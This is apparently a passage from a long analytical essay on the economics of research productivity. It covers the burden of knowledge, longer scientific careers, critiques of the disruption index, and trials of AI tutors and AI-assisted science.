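With φ at −2, knowledge grows by 1 percent a year if the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year. At that rate, there would be about 20 times as many researchers after a century and 400 times as many after two.

The first century looks feasible. According to Charles Jones, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand people. Twenty times as many would be 200 million, but 400 times as many would be 4 billion, about half of everyone now alive. *The fall of the innovation empire and its possible rise* (Gold, 2021) recounts a similar argument from 1963, when the historian of science Derek de Solla Price calculated that the number of scientists had grown exponentially since the 17th century and warned that such growth must eventually slow and stop.

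Growth in the number of researchers may already be slowing. US research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the rich countries of the OECD, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. The slowdown almost disappears when China and Russia are included, but some Chinese research in those years went into catching up with existing technology.

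There are still many people to recruit into research. Women made up less than 12 percent of US inventors in 2016, and China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. Charles Jones estimates that three times as many researchers would eventually raise the level of knowledge by 44 percent, and seven times as many by 91 percent. But once the new recruits are at work, growth falls back to the rate that population allows.

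If the population shrinks, the same equation does put a ceiling on knowledge. When the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work by today's number of researchers. If knowledge now grows by 1 percent a year and φ is −2, it can never exceed its present level by more than 59 percent. Even with φ at 1, when past discoveries help as much as the standard models allow, it can only reach 2.7 times its present level. The falling number of people creates this ceiling, and a heavier burden of knowledge would lower it. In the high-income countries as a group, birth rates are already so low that the population would eventually shrink without immigration.

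### How the burden enters the equation

The exponent φ combines all the effects of existing knowledge on new research. Better instruments raise it, and running out of easy discoveries lowers it. Isolating the burden of knowledge requires a model of how much one researcher can know.

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) assumes that if the world has A pieces of knowledge, one researcher can use A^φ of them, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is ½, a researcher can use 100 pieces out of 10,000, or 1 percent. When the total reaches a million, a later researcher can use 1,000, which is ten times as many pieces but only 0.1 percent of the total.

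Researchers in this model make discoveries by combining what they know. A researcher with 100 pieces of knowledge can combine them in 2^100 ways, but most combinations are useless or already familiar. In the version that matches the standard equation, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so each extra piece of knowledge adds the same amount to her output. Her yearly output is then proportional to A^φ, and a heavier burden means a lower φ.

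This version cannot explain an exponent of −2. At worst φ falls to zero, when each researcher can use no more pieces than her predecessors could. Her output then stays constant, and research productivity falls only as fast as knowledge grows, by perhaps 1 or 2 percent a year. For φ to be negative, researchers must add less each year than their predecessors did, so either the burden does harm in other ways or something else is also slowing them down. (The comparison is loose, because A counts pieces of knowledge in this model and stands for productivity in the estimates.)

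### How many research years have gone

One of those other ways is to shorten the time each person spends on research between the end of training and the end of their career. This has the same effect on the equation as employing fewer researchers.

A researcher who starts work at 30 and retires at 65 has 35 years for research. If the starting age rose by 0.65 years per decade, almost exactly the rate Benjamin Jones found for first patents, after a century researchers would start at 36.5 and have 28.5 years, a loss of 19 percent, or about 0.2 percent a year.

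Estimates for the whole US economy put the fall in research productivity at about 5 percent a year, roughly 25 times as much. Even the 30 percent loss of lifetime potential that Jones calculated for great innovators comes to less than 0.4 percent a year. If φ is −2 and starting ages then stop rising, the loss of 19 percent of research years eventually leaves knowledge only about 7 percent lower than it would otherwise be. The late start therefore can't be the main reason that progress now needs so many researchers.

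Any large effect must therefore come through specialization, teamwork or some other cause. Teams in science and engineering nearly doubled in size between 1955 and 2000. Even if the larger teams had achieved no more than the smaller ones, which is very unlikely, output per researcher would have fallen by only 1.4 percent a year. Gold reports that specialization among Jones's inventors grew by 6 percent per decade. If each researcher's work had lost value at the same rate, output per researcher would have fallen by another 0.6 percent a year.

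Together with the lost research years, these deliberately pessimistic figures add up to 2.2 percent a year, less than half of the estimated decline. The true effect could be larger, because patent classes don't capture specialization within a field and nobody has counted the good ideas that narrowly trained people never have. But the responses that appear in public records are too small to explain most of the decline.

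The trend in starting ages is a poor basis for predicting when people would have no years left for research. Extended in a straight line, it would leave none after about 540 years. That is nearly 40 times as long as the 14 years of data behind Jones's figure, and later data show no sign that the rise continued. The calculation also keeps the retirement age at 65 throughout.

A more basic objection is that people choose how long to train. One more year of study takes about 3 percent of the research years of a student who has 35 left, 10 percent if she has ten, and half if she has two. Students would narrow their fields or choose other careers long before they had no research years left. If research years fell by a constant 0.2 percent a year instead of a constant number of days, between 11 and 12 of the original 35 would be left after 540 years.

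Charles Jones makes the same point about schooling in general: people cannot spend more than 100 percent of their time in school. Americans born in the 1880s had about seven years of education and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later generations seem to have had slightly less. He also mentions a model in which the share of life that people spend learning rises forever toward 100 percent, so the years left for research keep shrinking but never reach zero.

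### A shortage of ideas or of people to work on them

In *Recombinant growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. The number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs produce a useful new idea, the total rises to 149. These ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield another 61 ideas, for a total of 210. Further rounds raise the total to 319, 607, 1,939 and then almost 19,000.

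But people would have to examine about 1.7 million pairs to take the last of those steps. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to develop promising ideas, rather than the supply of them, may ultimately limit growth.

If the researchers in the example can examine only 5,000 pairs in each period, they find 50 useful ones each time. The total goes from 100 to 150, 200 and 250, so its growth rate falls from 50 percent to 33 and then 25. This is the case in which φ is zero. The total has no ceiling, and the millions of unexamined pairs don't affect it.

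The burden of knowledge could also make each pair of ideas take longer to examine. To judge whether a method from statistics would help with a problem in genetics, someone has to understand both, and that takes longer as each subject gets deeper. If the time needed for each pair doubled whenever the stock of ideas doubled, researchers would find fewer useful pairs in each period and φ would be −1. The burden can therefore push φ below zero if it slows researchers' work as well as limiting what they know.

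Weitzman's limit is broader than the burden of knowledge, though. A drug company may have more promising molecules than it can afford to test, even if its chemists understand all of them. More money would shorten that backlog within a few years, but if the backlog were of ideas that too few people understood, money would help only after a new generation had trained.

### How far compression can go

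Compression lets newcomers skip material without any knowledge being lost. Mathematics has the clearest examples, because so much of it consists of notation and definitions. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) begins with multiplication, which turns a sum of seven twos into 2 × 7. Matrix notation goes further by turning a system of a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns into A**x** = **b**, which a mathematician can manipulate as if it were one equation.

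Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured compression in MathLib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems written in a language a computer can check. They compared each entry's length as written with its length after replacing every term with its definition, and every term in that definition with its own, down to the most basic symbols. The longest entry expanded to about 10^104 symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

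The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer of definitions, while the written length stayed about the same. Ten more layers would therefore let a mathematician express about a thousand times as much content in statements of about the same length. If students needed a fixed amount of time for each layer, training would lengthen very slowly even as mathematics grew exponentially.

Compression probably hasn't fully kept up with the growth of mathematics. A definition usually depends on several others, so a student may have to learn far more definitions than there are layers of them, and even a short one can take weeks to understand. The age at which mathematicians publish their first article in a leading journal rose over several decades, which also suggests that compression has fallen short.

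The library is also a selective sample. Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny part of all valid mathematics, distinguished by being compressible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) adds that some statements have proofs that cannot be compressed, and that these are not typical of what people can understand or care about. Compression may seem to keep pace partly because mathematicians avoid questions where it fails. In that case the burden restricts which discoveries people make, and this restriction would not show up in their rate of publication.

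Knowledge in other sciences may be harder to compress into general theories. Biologists have no general theory that predicts what each of the roughly 20,000 protein-coding human genes does, so researchers have to study them one at a time. Databases let others look up the results, but a researcher who wants to know why two genes interact usually has to understand both.

### Obsolete knowledge, new fields and better teaching

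Some knowledge drops out of use, as Ptolemy's epicycles did. *Against the burden of knowledge* gives another example, the replacement of Greek geometric algebra by symbolic Arabic equations. The example simplifies the history, since al-Khwarizmi, who gave algebra its name, wrote his equations in words, and most modern symbols came centuries later. Even so, schoolchildren now solve in a minute problems that once needed a geometrical construction.

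Whether obsolescence can hold the burden steady depends on how fast new material arrives. If a field added 200 hours of required study every year while 2.5 percent of the existing requirement became obsolete, the total would rise until it reached 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. It would then stop rising, because 200 hours would also become obsolete each year. But if the yearly additions themselves grew by 2 percent a year, the total would eventually grow at the same rate. Obsolescence would make the requirement smaller than it would otherwise be, but wouldn't stop it from growing.

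A new field starts with little to learn, and people can move into it from older ones. For a generation after quantum mechanics emerged, physicists made great discoveries at younger ages. Gold is skeptical that new fields provide enough relief. He cites a study of solar and wind power, biotechnology and nanotechnology, where researchers could still routinely make simple, basic discoveries. It found that productivity was falling about as fast as in older industries. New fields also tend to require knowledge from old ones, and a student of nanotechnology, for example, still has to learn chemistry.

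New techniques sometimes reduce what a researcher in an established field needs to know. CRISPR, a method for editing genes, made many experiments much simpler and cheaper. Gold accepts this but thinks such savings have been too rare to reverse the general rise in costs.

Better teaching helps every field, but it would have to keep improving forever to offset a burden that never stops growing. Charles Jones explains why this is unlikely. Giving every researcher 20 years of education raises their productivity by a fixed amount, which does not grow from one generation to the next. For people's abilities to grow endlessly, learning would have to speed up in proportion to what the previous generation knew, so that a child whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill learned twice as much in an hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence for that.

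### What a true ceiling would require

Even if the population didn't fall, knowledge would stop growing if maintaining it took all of researchers' time. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) includes a model in which ideas become harder to produce and check as knowledge accumulates. If this burden outweighs the new ideas, knowledge stagnates or even declines.

A hypothetical community of 100 researchers shows how research could limit itself. They complete 1,000 tasks a year, and each task either adds a finding or teaches an old one to somebody new. Because people retire and forget, every finding has to be taught again every 20 years. When there are 20,000 findings, teaching takes up all 1,000 tasks and nobody discovers anything. Twice as many researchers could sustain 40,000 findings, so the limit rises with the number of people. Libraries raise it much further, because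 they can store a finding that nobody currently knows until someone needs it.

The burden alone could stop a field only if the time needed to learn it grew faster than compression, obsolescence and better teaching could shorten it, and teams could not divide the work any further. Most problems can be split among specialists, but someone usually has to understand how the parts fit together. If the most that any one member must learn takes 10 years, and that time grows by 1 percent a year, it will fill a career from 22 to 65 in a little under 150 years. Nobody has measured how fast this requirement grows, or whether it grows at all. Some people still do Nobel-winning work as graduate students, which suggests that in many fields it remains well short of a lifetime.

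For science as a whole to reach a ceiling, every field would also have to be in this position. As long as people could still make discoveries in one field, knowledge would keep growing and others could move there, even if they left behind problems they would rather have solved.

A field that reached the ceiling might not stay there. With no new discoveries, the amount to learn would stop rising, and each better textbook would leave students a little time for original work. Progress could then resume at the pace at which people simplified what they already knew. But simplifying a theory usually requires mastering it first, and anyone who had done that would have very little of her career left.

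## Whether longer lives would offset the burden

If people start research later because they have more to learn, they could make up for the lost years by stopping later. John Goodenough was 97 when he won the 2019 Nobel Prize in chemistry. *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?* (Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash, 2023) reports that he published ten journal articles and filed four US patent applications between then and 2023. Few people live that long, and fewer still do research at that age, but medicine might increase both numbers.

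### The arithmetic of longer careers

If careers start 0.65 years later each decade, as first patents once did, they have to end later by the same amount to keep the number of research years constant. After a century, a career that used to run from age 30 to 65 would run from 36.5 to 71.5. If the added years are only half as productive as the lost ones, careers have to end 1.3 years later each decade, and after a century researchers would work until 78.

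Researchers may also become less productive with each added year. Suppose the first year after 65 is worth half a year at full productivity, and each later year is worth 10 percent less than the one before. The extra years then add up to at most five fully productive years, however long the researcher lives (0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5). That is less than the 6.5 she would have lost after a century of increasingly late career starts.

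She would do much better if she aged more slowly and could work as well at 71 as people now do at 65. Postponing mental decline therefore matters more for research than postponing death, and longer lives don't necessarily bring later decline. US life expectancy rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century, mostly because fewer people died young, but Jones found that the age at which great innovators' productivity declined hardly changed.

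People with longer careers would also spend some of the extra time training. In the earlier example, where each halving of breadth reduces the value of a year's work by 16 percent, the best plan is to train for a fifth of the years before retirement. When the depth of a field doubles from 10 to 20, the best career loses 16 percent of its value. To recover that loss, a student would need about 57.4 good years before retirement instead of 50. But she would train for 11.5 years and cover only 57 percent of the field, whereas her predecessor covered all of it, so she would still need partners for many of her ideas. The next doubling would take another 8.6 years to offset.

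### How much scientists do late in their careers

Fons-Rosen and colleagues used printed directories to follow the faculty of US chemistry departments over 50 years. The number of papers the chemists published each year rose until about age 40, stayed level until about 60 and then fell markedly. New faculty members were 36 on average in 2005, four years older than in 1965. Over the same period, the chance that a 60-year-old would leave within ten years fell from about 75 percent to about 60 percent.

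If each of those 15 additional chemists in every 100 stayed ten years longer than they would have in 1965, the average career of those who reach 60 would lengthen by 1.5 years, less than half the time lost to starting later. Later retirement has therefore probably not offset later entry in this field.

Scientists who now work past 65 may also perform better than others would at that age, because the most able scientists tend to stay in research longest. Clancy's *age and the impact of innovations* describes a study by Yu and colleagues of about 7 million biomedical articles published between 1980 and 2009, which used the time since a scientist's first publication in place of age. Gerald Marschke, one of the study's researchers, told SciTechDaily that older scientists have "stood the test of time" but are on average past their best.

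Suppose that five of ten scientists are publishing one paper a year when they retire at 65. The other five keep working, and each publishes four papers a year at 50 and three at 70. The average at 70 among those still working is therefore three papers a year. If the first five had also stayed, and their output had not risen, the average would have been two at most. A general rise in the retirement age would mainly add working years for people who now retire.

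### Whether older scientists become less original

In *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, published in *Science* in May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans argue that the kind of originality scientists show changes as they age. The study covered 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, according to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026). The researchers measured career age from each scientist's first publication.

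The study measured disruption, using the disruption index, and novelty, which Pittwire (2026) describes as citing older research in new combinations. Novelty rose with career age, while disruption fell. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of 40 years or more, the chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive 10 percent fell sharply in every field studied.

Older scientists also rely on older literature. The average age of the works a scientist cites rises by about one month for each year of her career, which the researchers call the nostalgia effect. An earlier version of the study, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), found that a scientist's most-cited reference typically dates from just before her own first paper. The average age of cited works rose faster for scientists who had their greatest success early.

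This last result suggests that biology is not the only cause. Evans compares famous scientists to aging musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. Senior scientists also spend more time on administration and reviewing, which leaves less time for reading. If such pressures cause most of the decline, a drug that kept a 70-year-old scientist's brain young would do little to make her work more disruptive. But a scientist who started at 36 might be as open to new ideas at 56 as one who started at 30 was at 50. A late start would then be less of a disadvantage than it seems, because her most original years would also come later.

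The 2022 version also reports that scientists grow more critical of other people's work, particularly that of younger colleagues. The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 percent over 30 years of a career. But the researchers counted every citation that contrasted or compared results as critical, so their measure includes the ordinary comparisons that careful scientists make. Criticizing an idea can also help it. Einstein objected to quantum mechanics in his later years, and physicists later observed some of the strange effects he had presented as paradoxes.

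### The case against the disruption findings

Larrègue and Gingras wrote their critique of the disruption index in reply to the *Science* study. In their view, the study's findings about age show only that younger researchers have different citing habits from older ones.

Larrègue and Gingras's best evidence comes from the study's own country data. Cui and colleagues wrote that countries with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work. Larrègue and Gingras added the missing labels to the chart and found Iraq and Nigeria at the top. In Iraq, 57.5 percent of papers had a positive score, compared with 34.3 percent in India and 26.9 percent in China. Age can't explain the gap between Iraq and China, because the average career age was 5.2 years in Iraq and 5.4 in China. The ten countries with the most disruptive work averaged 1,836 publications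 each, compared with 27,196 for the ten with the least. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may cite local work instead of the references everyone else shares, which would raise the score without any breakthrough.

This is a strong reason not to rank countries by the index. It is a weaker objection to the finding on careers, which compares people at different stages in the same broad fields. That comparison has its own problem, because average disruption scores fell over the four decades between a scientist's first year of research and her 40th. A fair test has to rank each paper only against others from the same year. Larrègue and Gingras also object to treating recent references as better. Sociologists still cite Marx and Durkheim heavily, and nobody has shown that this holds sociology back.

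The other dispute is about retirement. Until the 1990s, most US universities could make professors retire at 70. Congress banned mandatory retirement for most workers in 1986 but gave universities a temporary exemption that expired at the end of 1993 (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018, *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering*). (Steimer attributes the change to the Supreme Court.) Cui and colleagues compared American and British scientists and concluded that the end of mandatory retirement caused the Americans to cite older literature.

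Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. References had been getting older in both countries since long before 1994. In another database, the average age of references between 1995 and 2024 was 10 years for the United States and 9.9 for the United Kingdom.

The estimated effect, a gap of 0.3 years or nearly four months, is also too large to be a plausible direct result of older professors. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu estimate that each year without mandatory retirement raised the average age of faculty by 0.07 to 0.11 years, or by roughly half a year after five years. If researchers' references get one month older with each year of their careers, that would make the average reference about two weeks older. The policy could have had so large an effect only if senior professors had also led many younger colleagues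 to cite older work. Cui and colleagues report such influence, but the comparison with Britain is poor evidence for it.

### Generalists late in life

Scientists vary widely around these average trends. Lin and colleagues divided 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years into four groups by how readily they entered new fields. In every group, scientists' work became less disruptive over their careers, but the quarter who moved most (the generalists) remained much more disruptive than the quarter who moved least (the specialists). Late in their careers, generalists were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as specialists were at the start of theirs.

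The generalists were also less attached to the literature they had read as students and kept citing newer work. Each move to a new field makes a scientist a beginner again, which Lin and colleagues think keeps her work fresh. If they are right, the decline comes partly from how people work, and longer careers could be worth more than the average trend suggests.

These results have other possible explanations. The generalists wrote more papers alone, and single-author papers tend to score higher on the disruption index whatever the author's age. Scientists who keep having original ideas may also move between fields to pursue them. Lin and Wu also worked on the *Science* study, and both studies depend on the index that Larrègue and Gingras reject.

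Generalists published fewer papers a year than specialists throughout their careers, which counts against them when universities hire and promote by output. Their numbers declined over the twentieth century, most steeply in the natural sciences. This decline may also cause further decline, because scientists tend to range about as widely as their doctoral advisers, and fewer generalists are left to train students. The burden of knowledge may have started the decline by making each new field slower to enter. If so, it is reducing the number of scientists who would gain most from a longer life.

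### What happens to a field when its star dies

A scientist who works longer also affects other people's careers. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who had died while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 of these scientists' narrow subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

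After a star scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Those other scientists had always written most of the papers, so their gain made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. The number of their papers in the top 1 percent by citations rose by 38 percent, while the number of little-cited papers did not grow.

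Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before, but they were not necessarily young. They took on its central questions while drawing on different and more recent literature. The stars had rarely had the formal power to keep them out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on NIH grant panels and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. After a star's death, outsiders' papers increased by about 13 percent if the star had been among the more highly cited, and by about 4 percent, which could be due to chance, if not.

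A star's death does not reduce what outsiders have to learn, so they would have stayed out if missing knowledge had been the only barrier. Some of the narrowness that looks like an effect of the burden of knowledge may therefore come from deference to the people who dominate a field. Knowledge may still have mattered, because outsiders entered more readily where the subfield's work was less tightly focused, though the difference (about 22 percent against 7 percent) was not statistically significant.

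Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long". This doesn't mean that science as a whole gains when they die. The counts exclude the star's own papers, and so any discoveries he or she would have gone on to make. The newcomers also came from other fields, which lost some of their attention. And by the disruption index, the new papers did not overturn earlier work. Planck's remark may fit scientific revolutions even less well, since earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than beginners do.

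### Who gets the posts

Longer careers can also keep young people out by filling the available jobs. Suppose a country has 1,000 research posts. If careers last 35 years, about 29 posts become vacant each year. If people start and retire 6.5 years later, careers still last 35 years and just as many posts become vacant.

The result is different if the added years are only half as productive, so that researchers have to work until 78 to do as much in a lifetime as their predecessors did. Careers then last 41.5 years, and only 24 posts a year become vacant. Each post produces 16 percent less per year, because researchers in their less productive years hold nearly a third of the posts. If everyone retired at 65 instead, fully productive people would hold all the posts, but the country would have to train 35 newcomers a year instead of 24. Longer careers therefore help if trained people are scarce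 but do harm if posts are scarce. Posts are scarce in US universities. Fons-Rosen and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent of graduate students become faculty members.

Ghaffarzadegan and Xu simulated this effect for US professors of science and engineering, whose average age rose from about 48 in 1995 to just over 50 in 2010. They attribute about half of the increase to later retirement, which kept older professors in their jobs and led universities to hire fewer young ones. If professors had kept retiring at the old rate, universities would have hired about 20 percent more people in 2010.

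They checked the result against real hiring. Some states had ended mandatory retirement several years before 1994, so the federal change affected only universities in other states. Hiring at those universities fell by an estimated 16 to 23 percent relative to universities in the states that had acted earlier. The estimate is rough because the survey sample was too small to show much about any single university.

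Blau and Weinberg (2017), in *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly*, found a much smaller figure, with lower retirement rates explaining only 8 percent of the rise in scientists' average age between 1993 and 2008. They attributed most of the rest to the large baby-boom generation growing older. Their study included scientists outside universities, and their model assumed that retirements do not affect hiring. That assumption is reasonable for a growing industry but less so for a university department with a fixed number of posts, so the larger estimate is more believable for professors.

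### Whether more posts would help

Universities could avoid the conflict between old and young by creating more posts. Fons-Rosen and colleagues favor this, partly because each generation of chemists in their data published more than the previous one had at the same age. This would be surprising if a growing burden were the main influence on output. But universities have also become more selective. About one in five graduate students got a post at a research university in the 1960s, compared with only about one in 20 by 2015.

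The history of these departments also shows the limits of hiring more people. During the 1960s, when federal research money and student numbers were growing quickly, chemistry departments hired three people for every one who left. By the 1980s they hired fewer people than left. As the large group from the 1960s aged, the average age of the faculty rose from 39 to 53. In the researchers' simulation, the slowdown in hiring by itself explains about half of that rise, and the later age of entry explains about a quarter. Later retirement explains only 6 percent by itself but much more when combined with the slowdown, because mandatory retirement ended just as the people hired in the 1960s reached their sixties.

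A single burst of hiring thus makes a profession younger for a while and older afterward. To stay younger, the profession has to keep growing. If careers run from age 30 to 70 and the number of posts is constant, the average researcher is 50. If posts grow by 2 percent a year, the average age falls to about 47.5, but sustaining that growth for a century requires seven times as many posts.

More posts would not remove the influence of a dominant scientist either, since outsiders who hesitate to challenge a star would still hesitate if there were more jobs. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu suggest a cheaper measure, in which senior professors give up their permanent posts but stay on in a role such as mentoring. This would free posts for younger people while keeping the older ones' knowledge. But a star who stayed in the department might still deter outsiders.

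### Changing fields in mid-career

A 2022 study by Cui and colleagues found that scientists who changed topics, moved to a new institution or worked with younger coauthors cited newer literature than their peers. The researchers could not tell whether these changes kept scientists up to date or whether scientists who were already up to date made them more often.

Even if changing fields renews a scientist's work, she has to learn the new field first. Suppose that after 20 years in one field she has 15 years left, and that she would be only half as productive if she stayed. Staying would give her the equivalent of 7.5 fully productive years. If she could learn a new field in three years and return to full productivity, moving would give her 12. She would get more done by moving as long as learning the new field took less than 7.5 years.

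If a longer life gave her 25 good years instead of 15, she could spend up to 12.5 of them learning a second field and still benefit from the switch. She would also keep her knowledge of the first field, so she could carry out some ideas that would otherwise need a partner. A long career could therefore restore some of the breadth lost to specialization, if she could still learn at 50 or 60 about as fast as a student. But as fields get deeper, the second one also takes longer to learn. Few employers would pay a scientist in her fifties to study for several years, and the pivot penalty suggests that her first papers in the new field would attract less notice than those she could have written in the old one.

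## Whether AI can offset the burden

Longer lives would give researchers more years in which to learn. AI might instead reduce how much they have to learn, or produce discoveries that nobody had to train for. It could help in four ways, each of which would remove a different part of the burden:

- AI tutors could teach people faster, so that reaching the frontier of a topic takes fewer years.
- AI tools could find and summarize work that a researcher has not learned. She would still need years of training in her own topic, but she would spend less of her career catching up.
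- AI could supply the expertise that a teammate would have brought. A researcher with a narrow training could then carry out broad ideas without the cost of coordinating with a partner.
- AI could do the research itself. Nobody would have to reach the frontier before a discovery, though people might have a lot to learn afterward if they wanted to understand it.

The earlier teamwork example gives a rough estimate of how much time faster teaching and AI expertise could save. In its hardest case, two people with 50 years each split two topics that each took ten years to learn, and lost 12 percent of their working time to coordination. Suppose AI tutors cut the time needed to learn a topic by a fifth, and an AI system can replace a human partner perfectly.

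| Help from AI | Years each person trains | Useful years of work for the two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 70 |
| Faster teaching | 8 | 74 |
| Expertise in the other topic | 10 | 80 |
| Both | 8 | 84 |

The two could also do 84 years of useful work when each topic took only four years to learn, so both kinds of help together would cancel the effect of topics becoming two and a half times as deep. But depth might keep growing. If it grew by 1 percent a year, a topic whose learning time tutors had cut from ten years to eight would take ten years again after about 22 years, unless the tutors kept improving.

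### Faster teaching

Randomized trials of AI tutors have produced very different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Google's AI, Gemini, in about half their lessons. Teachers planned these lessons, and students worked in pairs. Scores in the Gemini classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, though the comparison partly reflects how little students in those countries usually learn in a year.

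Stronger students gained most, which matters for research because future scientists tend to come from this group. The estimates imply that a student who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a student who began one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found much smaller gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Over two school years, students who had fallen behind in mathematics practiced on the website Khan Academy, which offered them an AI tutor. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without the tutor. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and only 14.5 percent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The small gains may therefore reflect how little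 students used the tutor rather than how well it could teach.

An AI tutor seems to have lowered grades at the University of Maryland. The university wanted to test the tutor before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 of its students (Barshay 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In fall 2025, 15 of the instructors, chosen at random, added the tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all courses, they were an estimated 0.29 standard deviations lower, with weaker statistical support.

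Students with the tutor also participated much less in online course activities, by 0.90 standard deviations. These activities included quizzes and assignments, so grades may have fallen partly because students handed in less work. About 74 percent of their requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and less than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work.

A larger trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), had the opposite result. The researchers helped instructors build AI tools for their own classes, such as coaches that questioned students and simulated clients for students to interview. The trial included 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 standard deviations when the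 researchers compared classes, and by 0.32 when they compared students.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to letting instructors design the tools. That may be part of the reason, but the Maryland instructors also chose the tutor's course materials and decided whether it would explain things directly or guide students toward an answer. The two trials also measured different outcomes, since supervised exams test what students can do alone, while final grades usually include other work.

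None of these trials tested research training. A doctoral student in immunology has to learn from papers that contradict one another and master experiments that often fail, and no exam shows when she has reached the frontier. The closest evidence comes from *StudentBench* (2026), which found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, but this graduate school admission test covers what students should know before they start.

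Even very good AI tutors might not make researchers start younger. In the earlier model with a constant penalty for narrowing, students would use the time saved to learn more of their field instead of finishing sooner. To see whether AI teaching was working, one would have to check whether researchers knew more of their field as well as whether they started younger.

### Finding knowledge without learning it

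A biologist who needs an unfamiliar statistical test can ask an AI system to choose one and write the code. She can then use the test without learning how it works, much as a software entrepreneur uses a laptop. AI can also reduce the time researchers spend reading after their training. In an earlier example, a scientist spent a fifth of a 40-year career catching up with her field. Halving that time would give her four more years for research, more than many people would gain from retiring later.

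The biologist still has to know enough to ask the right question. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Cohn is writing about people who want mathematicians to give them answers without explanations, but the same problem arises when a scientist relies on a summary of a field she has never studied. If she doesn't know that her measurements depend on one another, she may ask for a statistical test that assumes they are independent.

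AI may help with this problem more than a search engine does, because it can return information that nobody asked for. It might flag that the biologist's measurements look dependent, or that a chemist's method would solve a problem in cell biology. A search engine returns such a connection only to someone who already suspects it. The chemist would still need some knowledge of cell biology, or a colleague who had it, to decide whether the suggestion was worth a year of her time.

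### Scientists who already use AI

Large studies of publications show how the careers of scientists who use AI differ from those of scientists who don't, although they don't separate searching from other uses of AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analyzed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI methods, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent of the total. The table compares scientists and teams with and without AI. Junior scientists are those who have not yet led a project.

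| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years until a junior scientist leads a project | 8.70 | 7.33 | −1.37 years |
| Junior scientists per team | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists per team | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| Team size | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

If AI relieved part of the burden, scientists who used it should be ready to lead sooner and need fewer collaborators. The data fit both predictions. AI users also published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations.

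But these are correlations, and the method could produce some of them even if AI had no effect. In the analysis of careers, a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing just one paper that used AI. Suppose every paper has a 0.75 percent chance of using AI. A scientist with three papers has about a 2 percent chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 30 papers has about a 20 percent chance. AI users would look more productive only because scientists who publish more have more chances to count as AI users.

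The finding that AI users become leaders earlier has a similar problem. Hao and colleagues treat the last author of a paper as its leader, as is customary in these sciences. If names were listed in random order, an author would come last on about 14 percent of papers when teams average 6.9 people, and on about 18 percent when they average 5.6. People in smaller teams would therefore count as leaders sooner even if they were no better prepared. When the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, AI users still published more and received more citations, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish what caused the differences.

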